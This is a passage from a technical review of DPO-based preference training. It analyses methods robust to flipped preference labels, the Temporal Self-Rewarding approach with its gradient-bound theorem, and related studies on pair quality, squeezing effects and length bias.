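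The last term is smallest when the margin is zero, so it discourages any strong preference. Training starts with plain DPO and then mixes in the corrected loss, giving it more weight for pairs where one state dominates. In the ablations, removing the flip state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie state lowered it only to 57.6%.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the probability that its label reports the true preference. The loss is

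$$-\log\big[w\,\sigma(\beta m)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-\beta m)\big]+\text{penalty}(w),$$

where the penalty is zero at $w=1$ and grows as $w$ falls, up to a ceiling. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. A pair keeps its full weight if the model agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly.

Taking the logarithm after mixing the two probabilities makes a large difference for labels that the model strongly contradicts. The table shows how hard a label pushes the margin up, with $\beta=0.1$:

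| Margin before the update | Plain DPO | CREAM, $C=0.8$ | Reliability-Weighted DPO, $w=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.731 | 0.531 | 0.327 |
| −30 | 0.953 | 0.753 | 0.119 |

The labels that contradict the model most have the most influence under plain DPO and CREAM. This loss reduces their influence even at the same $w$, and in practice $w$ would fall too.

No such method can reliably detect flipped labels on close pairs, because an unflipped label could easily have gone either way too. If the true preference has strength $d$ (the true value of $\beta m$) and half of labels are flipped, then even someone who knew $d$ would misjudge whether a label had been flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That is 27% for $d=1$ and 5% for $d=3$.

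### What they recover from random flips

*PLC-DPO* reports that its model, trained with 30% of labels flipped at random, beat a model trained with DPO on clean labels for 61.9% of prompts. The test used only the 80 Vicuna prompts, so the figure has a standard error of more than 5 points. In a larger comparison, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two passes over about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and repeated each run with three random seeds. A separate reward model judged the answers to 2,000 prompts.

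| Win rate against DPO on clean labels (%) | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO, given the true rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Both pairwise methods seem to undo the damage completely. Conservative DPO, which has the same loss as CREAM, did worse than no correction, so uniform softening doesn't reliably fix wrong labels. CREAM's benefit over several rounds probably comes more from keeping the margin bounded than from correcting labels.

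The methods repaired fewer labels than one might infer from the win rates. Reliability-Weighted DPO lowered the weight of about 30% of the flipped pairs, but also of 11% to 13% of the correct ones. With 30% of labels flipped, only half of the pairs it marked down were mislabeled. Its settings also kept every weight above 0.54, so it never reversed a label. It did better in simulations where only clear-cut pairs were flipped, where it detected 95% of the flips and 91% of the pairs it flagged were mislabeled. A language model's margins separate correct from incorrect labels much less clearly.

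Two other results support this. Both methods beat plain DPO even with no flipped labels, so part of their advantage doesn't come from handling the injected errors, though UltraFeedback may contain natural ones. But both ranked held-out pairs less accurately. With 30% of labels flipped, plain DPO ranked 65.3% correctly, PLC-DPO 61.0% and Reliability-Weighted DPO 61.2%. The two methods' models wrote answers that the reward model scored higher, but were worse than plain DPO's at telling good answers from bad. That may be acceptable in ordinary training, but it could be a serious problem in a self-rewarding loop that takes its next labels from the implicit reward.

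The two papers report conflicting results on which pairs PLC-DPO corrects. *PLC-DPO* reports that with 20% of labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.473 on the flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others. Luo and colleagues found that the corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Timing may explain the conflict. *PLC-DPO* reports weights accumulated during training, whereas Luo and colleagues recomputed them from the final model, which had by then trained on every pair twice and could have learned the wrong labels. For their own method, they used weights from the second pass, before training had finished, so the comparison probably favors their method.

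### Why a judge's systematic errors are harder

Randomly flipped labels stand out because the correct labels outweigh them, but a biased judge changes what the model learns from the labels as a whole. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer except when the shorter one is obviously better. A model trained on its labels learns to prefer longer answers, so the labels that contradict the model most are the obvious cases that the judge got right. A method that reverses contradicted labels would reverse these correct labels first.

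Luo and colleagues formalize this in a linear model, where each pair has a list of features and the true preference is a direction in feature space. They consider flips that make the labels follow a second direction wherever the two directions disagree. Plain DPO is drawn towards the second direction, and Reliability-Weighted DPO, which starts from the DPO solution, stays near it. This can happen even when only a minority of labels are flipped. Their guarantee that Reliability-Weighted DPO finds the flips therefore assumes that the initial fit already points towards the true preference.

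In their simulations, random label flips mainly made the learned preference too weak. At a flip rate of 20%, Reliability-Weighted DPO removed about 70% of the excess error that plain DPO had over a fit on the correct labels. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution, they also changed the direction of the learned preference. Plain DPO was then off by 24 degrees and Reliability-Weighted DPO by 22, compared with 9 for a fit on the correct labels. At a flip rate of 40%, no method recovered the direction. The simulations were also easier than a real self-rewarding loop because every method could tune its settings on a validation set with clean labels, which such a loop doesn't have.

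*PLC-DPO* acknowledges the same weakness, noting that the margin can mislead when the model and its reference share systematic errors. Neither paper tests its method on labels the model made itself. If those labels come from the implicit reward and the reference model stays the same, every margin is positive at the start, because the label was chosen to match it. The formulas suggest that Reliability-Weighted DPO would then give every pair full weight and behave like plain DPO until some margin turned negative. PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin first, so it would shift weight towards the reversed label on pairs where the model's preference is weaker than average. That might usefully soften the labels on close pairs, but it would not correct the model's most confident mistakes.

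With a prompted judge, the margin is separate evidence, and either method could catch labels that are inconsistent with the rest. This correction could work well when the judge's scores vary at random from one pair to the next. If the judge consistently prefers longer responses, the check has to come from something without that bias, such as a known answer, an outside reward model or a direct penalty on length.

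## Taking rejected answers from an older model and chosen ones from a newer one

Temporal Self-Rewarding, presented at ICML in 2026, addresses preference pairs whose two answers are too similar for the model to learn much from. Wang and colleagues (a different team from CREAM's) argue that the plain self-rewarding loop drifts towards such pairs because one model writes both answers, so training improves its worst answers along with its best. They therefore take rejected answers from the model as it was before any self-rewarding, and chosen answers from a temporary model trained one step ahead.

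### The measured convergence

Wang and colleagues ran the plain loop on Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds and examined the pairs it trained on. GPT-4o-mini scored both answers in each pair, using the five-point prompt that the model uses to judge itself, so the judge was the same in every round. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores shrank ninefold. Over the same rounds, the vectors representing the two answers in the model's last layer rapidly became more similar, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The team attributes this convergence to the loss of diversity that earlier studies found after reinforcement learning.

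The score gap could also have shrunk because the scale stops at five, which leaves the best answers less room to score above the rest as quality improves. Worse judging by the model could shrink the gap too, because the model picks the pair and GPT-4o-mini only scores it. A model that picked its best and worst answers at random would produce an average gap of zero, however varied its answers were. If the spread in quality fell to a third and the model's picks became a third as informative, the gap would shrink ninefold. The cap on scores can't explain the rise in similarity, though, so some of the convergence is probably real.

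The model kept learning while the gap was closing. The plain loop's AlpacaEval win rate rose in all four rounds, so "collapse", the team's word for the eventual result, is too strong for what they measured.

### One round in two phases

In this method, M0 is the model after fine-tuning on answering and judging examples, which Yuan and the CREAM team call M1. With $M_i$ for the current model, the first phase, anchored rejection, runs like this:

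1. $M_i$ and M0 each write seven answers to every prompt.
2. $M_i$ scores all fourteen.
3. $M_i$'s highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest scorer of all fourteen becomes the rejected one. If the two models' lowest scores are equal, the algorithm takes $M_i$'s answer.
4. If the chosen answer has the higher score, the pair goes into the training set. DPO on these pairs turns $M_i$ into a temporary future model, $M_f$.

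The second phase, future-guided chosen, then upgrades the pairs:

5. $M_f$ writes seven more answers to every prompt, and $M_i$ scores them.
6. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place. The rejected answer stays the same.
7. DPO on the new pairs, starting again from $M_i$, produces $M_{i+1}$.

The algorithm then discards $M_f$ and keeps only its answers. Each round therefore needs 21 answers per prompt and two DPO runs, so the team compared two rounds of this method with four of the plain loop.

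Here is one prompt from the second round, with invented scores. The current model is M1.

| Answers written by | Scores given by M1 | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 4, 3, 4, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 4 | 3 |
| M0 | 3, 2, 4, 3, 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 1 |
| $M_f$ | 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 5 | 3 |

The plain loop would use only the first row and train on an answer scored 4 against one scored 3. Anchored rejection replaces the answer scored 3 with M0's answer, which scored 1. The best answer from the future model, $M_f$, scores 5, so it replaces the answer scored 4, and the final pair is 5 against 1. If $M_f$'s best answer had scored 4 or lower, the pair would have stayed at 4 against 1.

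The second phase can also produce a pair from a prompt that yielded none in the first. If all fourteen answers from M1 and M0 had scored 3, there would have been no pair to train on, but a single answer from $M_f$ scoring 4 would create one.

The check in step 6 is weaker than it looks because $M_i$ judges the results after $M_f$ has trained on $M_i$'s preferences. A higher score may only show that $M_f$ has learned $M_i$'s biases.

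Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help if plain self-rewarding brings no improvement at all, because the future model's answers would be no better.

### The first round and the top of the scale

In the first round, the current model is M0, so the "older" answers are just seven more samples from the same model. Anchoring only enlarges the pool for the rejected answer from seven to fourteen, but that is enough to widen the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. If scores followed a bell curve, the lowest of seven would lie 1.35 standard deviations below the mean on average, and the lowest of fourteen 1.70. With the chosen answer still the best of seven, the expected gap would grow from 2.70 to 3.06 standard deviations, or by 13%.

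Rejected answers come from an older model only from the second round on, and the experiments stopped after two rounds. Any first-round advantage over the plain loop must therefore come from the extra samples or the future model.

Part of the future model's contribution also comes from sampling more answers. Even if $M_f$ were no better than $M_i$, seven more answers would raise the expected best score from 1.35 to 1.70 standard deviations above the mean. Isolating the benefit of using the future model would require comparing $M_f$'s seven answers with seven more from $M_i$.

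The scoring scale also limits the second phase. Scores from the additive prompt should normally be whole numbers up to five. An answer from $M_f$ has to score strictly higher than the current chosen one, which is impossible if that one already has a 5. Suppose $M_i$ gives a 5 to 10% of its own answers, independently. Then the chance that at least one of seven gets a 5 is $1-0.9^7$, or 52%, so $M_f$ can't contribute a chosen answer for about half of the prompts. If $M_i$ gives a 5 to 30% of its answers, that rises to 92% of the prompts.

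So the second phase would switch off as the model improved or its judging became more generous. Averaging three scores per answer, as Yuan and colleagues did, would help, because an answer scoring 5 could then replace one scoring 4.67. But the Temporal Self-Rewarding algorithm uses only one score per answer.

### Deriving the gradient bound

The difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities sets the direction of the DPO gradient. Wang and colleagues support their diagnosis with a theorem that bounds this difference by the distance between the answers' representations.

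Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the representations of the chosen and rejected answers. Write $g(h)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x)$ for the gradient of an answer's log-probability, treated as a function of its representation. Let $J(h)$ be the matrix of derivatives that shows how $g$ changes as $h$ moves. Along the straight line from $h_l$ to $h_w$, the small changes in $g$ add up to

$$g(h_w)-g(h_l)=\int_0^1 J\big(h_l+\lambda(h_w-h_l)\big)\,(h_w-h_l)\,d\lambda.$$

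The total can't exceed the largest rate of change on the line times the length of the line:

$$\|g(h_w)-g(h_l)\|\le C\,\|h_w-h_l\|,\qquad C=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\big\|J\big(h_l+\lambda(h_w-h_l)\big)\big\|.$$

$C$ is finite if $J$ is continuous, because a continuous function has a maximum on a closed line segment. Including DPO's weight gives a bound on the whole gradient for one pair with margin $m$:

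$$\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}\|\le\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,C\,\|h_w-h_l\|.$$

If the representations converge while $C$ stays bounded, the gradient goes to zero and learning stops, which is the mathematical reason for keeping the two answers apart.

### What the bound leaves open

An upper bound limits how much the model can learn from a close pair, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn much from a distant one. With $C=10$, a distance of 0.01 keeps the difference in gradients to at most 0.1. A distance of 2 allows a difference of up to 20, but the actual difference could still be 0.05. The bound also doesn't depend on which answer is better. Swapping the labels leaves the distance unchanged, so a pair with a large distance can just as well produce a large update in the wrong direction.

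The measurements don't quite match the theorem either, because the theorem requires the distance to approach zero and the team measured cosine similarity. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, the distance is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. A rise in similarity from 0.50 to 0.98 therefore cuts the distance only from 1.0 to 0.2, though it looks like near-total convergence. Vectors that differ in length can be far apart even when they point in the same direction.

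$C$ also varies from pair to pair and changes as the model trains. For example, two solutions to a sum that are identical except that one ends in 68 and the other in 63 may have very close representations. But where they differ, DPO raises the model's score for the 8 and lowers its score for the 3 by the same amount, and this amount doesn't depend on how similar the rest of the text is. The model can learn exactly the right distinction from this pair. This is consistent with the theorem only because $C$ can be very large for such a pair.

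Similar pairs can also do harm, which a theorem about vanishing gradients doesn't reveal. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied cases where DPO makes the *chosen* answer less probable. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the two answers' gradients. DPO moves the parameters in the direction $g_w-g_l$, which changes the chosen answer's log-probability at a rate proportional to

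$$g_w\cdot(g_w-g_l)=\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l.$$

If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 1.5 and their cosine similarity is 0.9, the result is $1-1.35=-0.35$. The chosen answer becomes less probable, but the margin still grows because the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability moves to other answers. In one experiment, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

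The same effect appeared when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts across their datasets, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop.

These results support using distinct pairs more strongly than the gradient bound does, but they also cast doubt on how Wang and colleagues measured similarity. Razin and colleagues' score adds up the hidden vectors at every token, using a formula that mirrors the calculation above. Among sets of 512 training pairs, it correctly predicted which would lower the chosen answers' probability most. The inner product of the two answers' last hidden vectors, which is closer to the measure in Temporal Self-Rewarding,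 did not predict this.

### From text to representations

The theorem's proof assumes a "bijection" between texts and representations, which means that every text has its own vector and every vector belongs to a text. The first half of this assumption has good support. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard Transformer, different texts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two texts with the same vector. (*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that the proof concerns real numbers, whereas actual models work with rounded ones.)

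The second half is false, because there are finitely many texts up to any given length but infinitely many vectors, so almost every vector belongs to no text. The proof then treats the probability of a text as a density over vectors, with a correction factor that contains the derivative of the representation with respect to the text. This derivative doesn't exist, because text can't change by an infinitely small amount. Even if it existed, the factor would depend on the model's parameters, because the model uses them to compute the representation. Differentiating would then leave an extra term for each answer, and the proof drops these terms without showing that they cancel.

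Another problem is that the straight line from $h_l$ to $h_w$ generally passes, between its ends, through vectors that don't correspond to any text and therefore have no probability. The gradient $g$ is undefined at those vectors, so it has no derivative to bound.

The theorem is easy to repair but establishes little. For a finite set of texts with distinct vectors, we can define $C$ as the largest ratio of gradient difference to distance over all pairs. This $C$ is always finite, so the inequality holds without any bijection or density. But it would also hold for almost any other assignment of distinct vectors to texts, even a random one. The inequality is informative only if $C$ is small, which it may not be, given pairs like the 68 and the 63.

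### A margin of zero is the normal starting point

In their appendix, Wang and colleagues also treat a margin near zero as a symptom. They reason that the new model in the plain loop starts out almost identical to its reference $M_i$, so both separate the answers equally well and the margin approaches zero.

But when a DPO run starts from its reference model, every pair begins with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, whether its answers scored 5 and 1 or are paraphrases of each other. Temporal Self-Rewarding starts both of its DPO runs from $M_i$ and uses $M_i$ as the reference, so its margins also begin at zero.

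The appendix then states that the method keeps the gradient strong by keeping $\beta m$ large and positive, but DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows. At $\beta m=3$, it is less than a tenth of its starting value. Distinct pairs may well reach a large margin sooner, which would be a sign of fast learning, but the gradient would then weaken.

### A firmer basis for the diagnosis

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a result that supports the concern about convergence without using representations. Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be how often an answer appears as the chosen one and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ how often it appears as the rejected one, and suppose the two are drawn independently. The model that minimizes the DPO loss is then

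$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

If chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, the ratio between their probabilities is 1 everywhere and the best model is the reference model. Individual pairs still have gradients, which cancel on average but not exactly when there are only a few thousand pairs. The remainder is noise, so on this account a training loop would drift at random once its chosen and rejected answers had converged.

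With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 10, so even a small difference can matter. An answer that is 10% more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones would become $1.1^{10}\approx2.6$ times as probable, before rescaling. One pass over the data at a low learning rate won't change the probability that much, so in practice a smaller difference mostly means slower and noisier learning.

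*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) approaches the same relationship from the other side. If the chosen answers come from the reference model, which rejected answers would lead DPO to a given target model $\pi^*$? The condition in the paper implies

$$\pi_l(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, an answer that should become twice as probable needs to be only about 7% less common among the rejected answers than among the chosen ones. In theory, then, the two sets can look almost the same and still contain all the information needed for training.

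The first formula also shows a risk in taking chosen and rejected answers from different models. If there were no selection by the judge, and every chosen answer came from $M_f$ and every rejected one from M0, the ratio would be $\pi_f/\pi_0$. Its logarithm is the implicit reward of $M_f$ measured against M0, so DPO would reward whatever training had changed so far, good or bad. If the model had become wordier since M0, wordiness would help distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and the next round would strengthen it. The judge's selection adds information about quality but doesn't remove this effect.

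### How far apart the two answers should be

Experiments outside the self-rewarding loop confirm that models learn little from pairs of answers with similar scores, but they don't learn the most from pairs with the widest gap. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, generated 200 answers per prompt, scored them with a separate reward model, picked answers at seven points in the score distribution, and trained models on all 21 combinations. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean, rejecting an answer one standard deviation above the mean gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.63%. Moving the rejected answer to two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate to 48.18%, about three points higher than with the usual best-against-worst pairs.

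The best-against-worst pairs also had the lowest training loss, which suggests they were too easy. Using answers three or four standard deviations below the mean as the rejected ones worked equally poorly.

By this measure, anchored rejection probably starts out in the useful range. The lowest of fourteen answers from the current model averages 1.7 standard deviations below that model's mean. If M0's mean were one standard deviation lower and its spread the same, the lowest of its seven answers would average about 2.35 standard deviations below the current model's mean. But M0 never changes, so each time the current model improved, the rejected answers would fall further behind it and further past the best point.

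Pan and colleagues tested the effects of chosen and rejected answers separately, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model on answers sorted into five quality levels and averaging three runs per setting. On UltraFeedback prompts, when they kept the worst answer as the rejected one and raised the chosen one from the second-lowest level to the highest, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected one from the worst level to the second-best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. In another test with identical chosen answers, nearly doubling the score gap added 1.4 points.

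This suggests that taking chosen answers from a newer model (future-guided chosen) should matter more than taking rejected ones from an older model (anchored rejection). *AIR* (2025), a study of preference data, likewise found that training on a pair of answers scoring 9 and 7 works better than training on a pair scoring 3 and 1. However, Wang and colleagues' own ablation suggests that anchored rejection matters more.

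Pan and colleagues show that DPO still works when the rejected answers keep improving. If the chosen answers are good and fixed and the rejected ones come from the current model, DPO with a small $\beta$ behaves almost like ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers. In their experiments, the two methods gave similar results. The plain loop can't rely on this, because its chosen answers come from the model itself, and Yuan and colleagues gained nothing by fine-tuning on those. Still, the result strengthens the case for finding better chosen answers.

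### The cost of rejecting old answers

Rejected answers from an older model also carry a risk, because the current model may already assign them a low probability. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) describes the squeezing effect, which occurs when training pushes an already low probability down further.

Suppose that at some point in a rejected answer, the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the rejected answer contains the third. The chosen answer took a different course earlier, so it has no direct influence here. One gradient step of size 1 on the model's scores for the three tokens changes the probabilities like this:

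| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Token in neither answer | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Rejected token | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The uninvolved token lost more probability than the rejected one, and the most likely token gained all the lost probability. When this happens at many positions, the model puts even more probability on the outputs that were already most likely.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the effect in a 410-million-parameter model trained on fixed preference data. DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected answers by 26.35 and of the chosen answers by 11.90, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85. The margin between chosen and rejected answers grew by about 14, so training was going well by that measure. When they weakened the downward push on rejected answers that were already improbable, the margin grew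 by only 8.48, but the log-probability of the chosen answers rose by 1.17.

In their appendix, Wang and colleagues expect the current model to give M0's poor answers a very low probability, and they argue that this is a strength because it provides a clear signal of what to avoid. According to Mouiche and Bahi, pushing the probability down further at that point becomes destructive. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that answers sampled from the current model usually lie where the model is confident, which weakens the squeezing effect. Anchored rejection gives up part of this protection, which the plain loop has because it samples rejected answers from the current model.

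The effect was probably mild in the two-round experiments, because M1 was only one round of training past M0. In a longer run, M0's answers would become less likely with every round, but training would keep using them as the rejected answers.

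## What separating the two sources achieved

On Llama-3.1-8B, two rounds of Temporal Self-Rewarding gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 29.44%, compared with 19.69% after four rounds of the plain loop. Wang and colleagues give the same two figures in their ICML 2026 abstract as in their August 2025 preprint. In the abstract they also report, without giving numbers, that the strategy helps in online reinforcement learning on maths problems.

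The team produced M0 by fine-tuning each base model on 5,000 answering examples and the 1,871 judging examples. Each self-rewarding round then used new prompts from Open Assistant and UltraFeedback. One passage in the preprint gives 5,000 prompts per round, while another describes 20,000 prompts split into five equal parts, which makes 4,000. The team used GPT-4o as the judge for all the benchmarks, so the win rates aren't directly comparable with Yuan's.

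The full method's lead over the plain loop is too large to be sampling noise in the benchmark. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 27.94%, against 19.92% for the plain loop, and with 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the full method scored 14.6 and the plain loop's best round scored 9.4, with 95% intervals that don't overlap. Each setting had only one training run, though, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between runs.

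The full method also did slightly better than the plain loop on four tasks outside the training data. GSM8K accuracy was 53.0% at the start, 55.0% after the plain loop and 56.3% after the full method. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the full method reached 26.2% and the plain loop 23.8%, a difference of four problems. The full method also scored slightly higher on ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

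### The future model at equal numbers of training runs

A round of the full method takes two DPO runs, so comparing it round by round with a simpler method flatters it. The ablation by Wang and colleagues includes four rounds of anchored rejection without the future model, which makes it possible to line up all three methods by training runs:

| Llama-3.1-8B, by number of DPO runs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
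|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%), plain loop | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
| Win rate (%), old rejected answers only | 11.61 | 19.69 | 27.20 | 29.06 |
| Win rate (%), full method | – | 19.07 | – | 29.44 |
| Length-controlled (%), plain loop | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| Length-controlled (%), old rejected answers only | 14.35 | 20.96 | 24.75 | 25.73 |
| Length-controlled (%), full method | – | 20.48 | – | 27.94 |

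(The ablation table in the preprint gives 24.08 instead of 20.48 for the full method's first round. Three other tables give 20.48, so 24.08 is probably a typing error.)

After four runs, old rejected answers account for nearly all of the improvement in the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate. Adding the future model raises that rate by 0.4 points, the length-controlled rate by 2.2 and the Arena-Hard score by 1.2. After two runs, the full method is slightly behind the version without the future model on both AlpacaEval measures. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the older model matters more, but the future model's contribution looks smaller when the methods are compared after the same number of runs than in their round-by-round comparison.

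The future model might add so little because, in the first round, the temporary model $M_f$ is the same model that anchored rejection alone would keep as M1. The full method discards $M_f$ and trains M0 again on pairs that include $M_f$'s answers, which gave a win rate of 19.07%. Keeping $M_f$ and training it for another round gave 19.69%. In both cases, the second training run builds on the results of the first.

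Using the future model reduces the number of prompts needed. At 4,000 prompts per round, the full method reached its result with 8,000 prompts, while four rounds of anchored rejection needed 16,000. The future model could therefore be worthwhile where good prompts are scarce.

The anchor's advantage also grew over the first three rounds, as expected from the method's design. In the first round, when the "old" model is still the current one and the only difference is a larger pool of answers, anchored rejection led the plain loop by 0.6 points. The lead was 4.0 points after the second round and 10.1 after the third, so the age of the rejected answers seems to matter more than the extra sampling. In the fourth round, however, anchored rejection gained 1.9 points and the plain loop gained 2.6. M0's answers may have become too easy to reject by then, though one round of one run is weak evidence.

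### Counting the generated answers

Wang and colleagues call the comparison equal in compute because both methods have four training runs, but the methods generate different numbers of answers, and the model must also score every answer. If the plain loop also samples seven answers per prompt, it generates 7 × 4 = 28 answers for every prompt in a round's set. The full method generates 21 × 2 = 42, and anchored rejection alone generates 14 × 4 = 56.

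A rough way to compare the compute is to count passes of the model over one answer. Generating an answer takes one pass, and scoring it takes about one more. Training on a pair takes about eight, because each of the two answers needs a pass through the reference model and a training step equivalent to about three passes. This estimate ignores the judge's written justifications and any prompts without a usable pair.

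| | Generating and scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, four rounds | 56 | 32 | 88 |
| Old rejected answers only, four rounds | 112 | 32 | 144 |
| Full method, two rounds | 84 | 32 | 116 |

By this estimate, the full method uses about a third more compute than the plain loop. The extra compute would be enough for a little over one more plain round, and the last such round added only 2.6 points, so it can't explain a lead of nearly 10 points. Also by this estimate, the full method uses about a fifth less compute than anchored rejection alone, which is a second practical advantage of the future model.

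The methods may also differ in how many pairs they train on. The plain loop discards prompts with tied scores, and ties should become more common as the answers become more alike. Anchored rejection would keep many of those prompts, so some of its benefit may come from having more training pairs. The preprint doesn't report how many pairs each method used.

### Where the method helped most

The results vary widely across the five models the team trained. All figures here come from each method's last round, after four DPO runs.

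| | Win rate (%), plain → full | Length-controlled (%), plain → full | Arena-Hard, plain → full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.42 → 8.20 | 3.37 → 3.41 | 2.3 → 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.69 → 29.44 | 19.92 → 27.94 | 8.8 → 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.91 → 33.66 | 35.57 → 38.70 | 38.9 → 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.14 → 35.90 | 21.53 → 34.01 | 21.5 → 34.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.58 → 35.16 | 25.48 → 30.58 | 12.8 → 15.7 |

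Qwen2.5-7B gained the most from the full method, and the plain loop stalled most clearly on that model. Its length-controlled rate under the plain loop rose only from 19.82% after one round to 21.53% after four. The full method added little on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which was still improving under the plain loop, from 29.42% to 35.57%. After two rounds, the plain loop was ahead on that model, 33.51% to 30.33%. We would expect this pattern if the method mainly repairs a stalled loop, in which case the benefit could be small for large models, which may not stall within four rounds.

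The plain loop barely improved the 3-billion-parameter model, so this model is close to the limit that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The full method more than doubled the model's win rate, but the length-controlled win rate was almost the same as with the plain loop. The gain therefore probably came from longer answers.

The authors also list as a limitation that they did not combine the method with training that improves the judge, such as Meta-Rewarding. That combination seems worth testing, since separating the sources of the two answers does not correct the judge that ranks them.

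### Longer answers and an outside judge

On Llama-3.1-8B, the average AlpacaEval answer grew from 1,324 characters before self-rewarding to 1,882 with the plain loop and 2,063 with the full method. Length explains only a small part of the full method's lead over the plain loop, which is 9.75 points before the length adjustment and 8.02 after it.

The picture changes when another model does the judging. The team repeated the experiment with AutoJ, an open judge model, in versions with 6 and 13 billion parameters. After four DPO runs the results were:

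| Judge during training | Win rate (%), plain → full | Length-controlled (%), plain → full |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 19.69 → 29.44 | 19.92 → 27.94 |
| AutoJ-6B | 22.36 → 28.57 | 20.95 → 22.30 |
| AutoJ-13B | 28.94 → 35.40 | 19.59 → 19.87 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method performs better regardless of the judge, and the ordinary win rates support this. But the length-controlled lead shrinks from 8 points to 1.4 with AutoJ-6B and 0.3 with AutoJ-13B. With AutoJ-13B, the second round raised the full method's ordinary win rate from 31.30% to 35.40% but lowered its length-controlled rate from 26.61% to 19.87%. Stopping after one round would have kept a lead of about 7 points over the plain loop at the same number of runs, although the ordinary win rate alone would have favored continuing.

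AutoJ-13B presumably rewards longer answers. Models trained with the full method probably learn this preference faster than those trained with the plain loop, because any drift towards longer answers since M0 becomes a consistent difference in length between the full method's chosen and rejected answers.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that a model trained with DPO can learn the direction of such a difference and go far beyond either example. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When both answers had three headings, the average after training was 6.1. Fine-tuning on only the chosen answers lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4.

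### Which half of the pair matters

Independent studies disagree about whether improving the chosen answer helps more than widening the gap between it and the rejected answer. Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers while holding the gap nearly constant raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points, far more than widening the gap alone did.

Geng and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and found nearly the opposite. They built 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, always labelling the larger model's answer as chosen. Average performance on 11 benchmarks rose with the average quality gap between the paired answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, and then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped little once they came from a model about as strong as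 the one in training. Training on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model paired with those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an average score of 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the standard Tülu 3 preference data, which relies on much stronger models.

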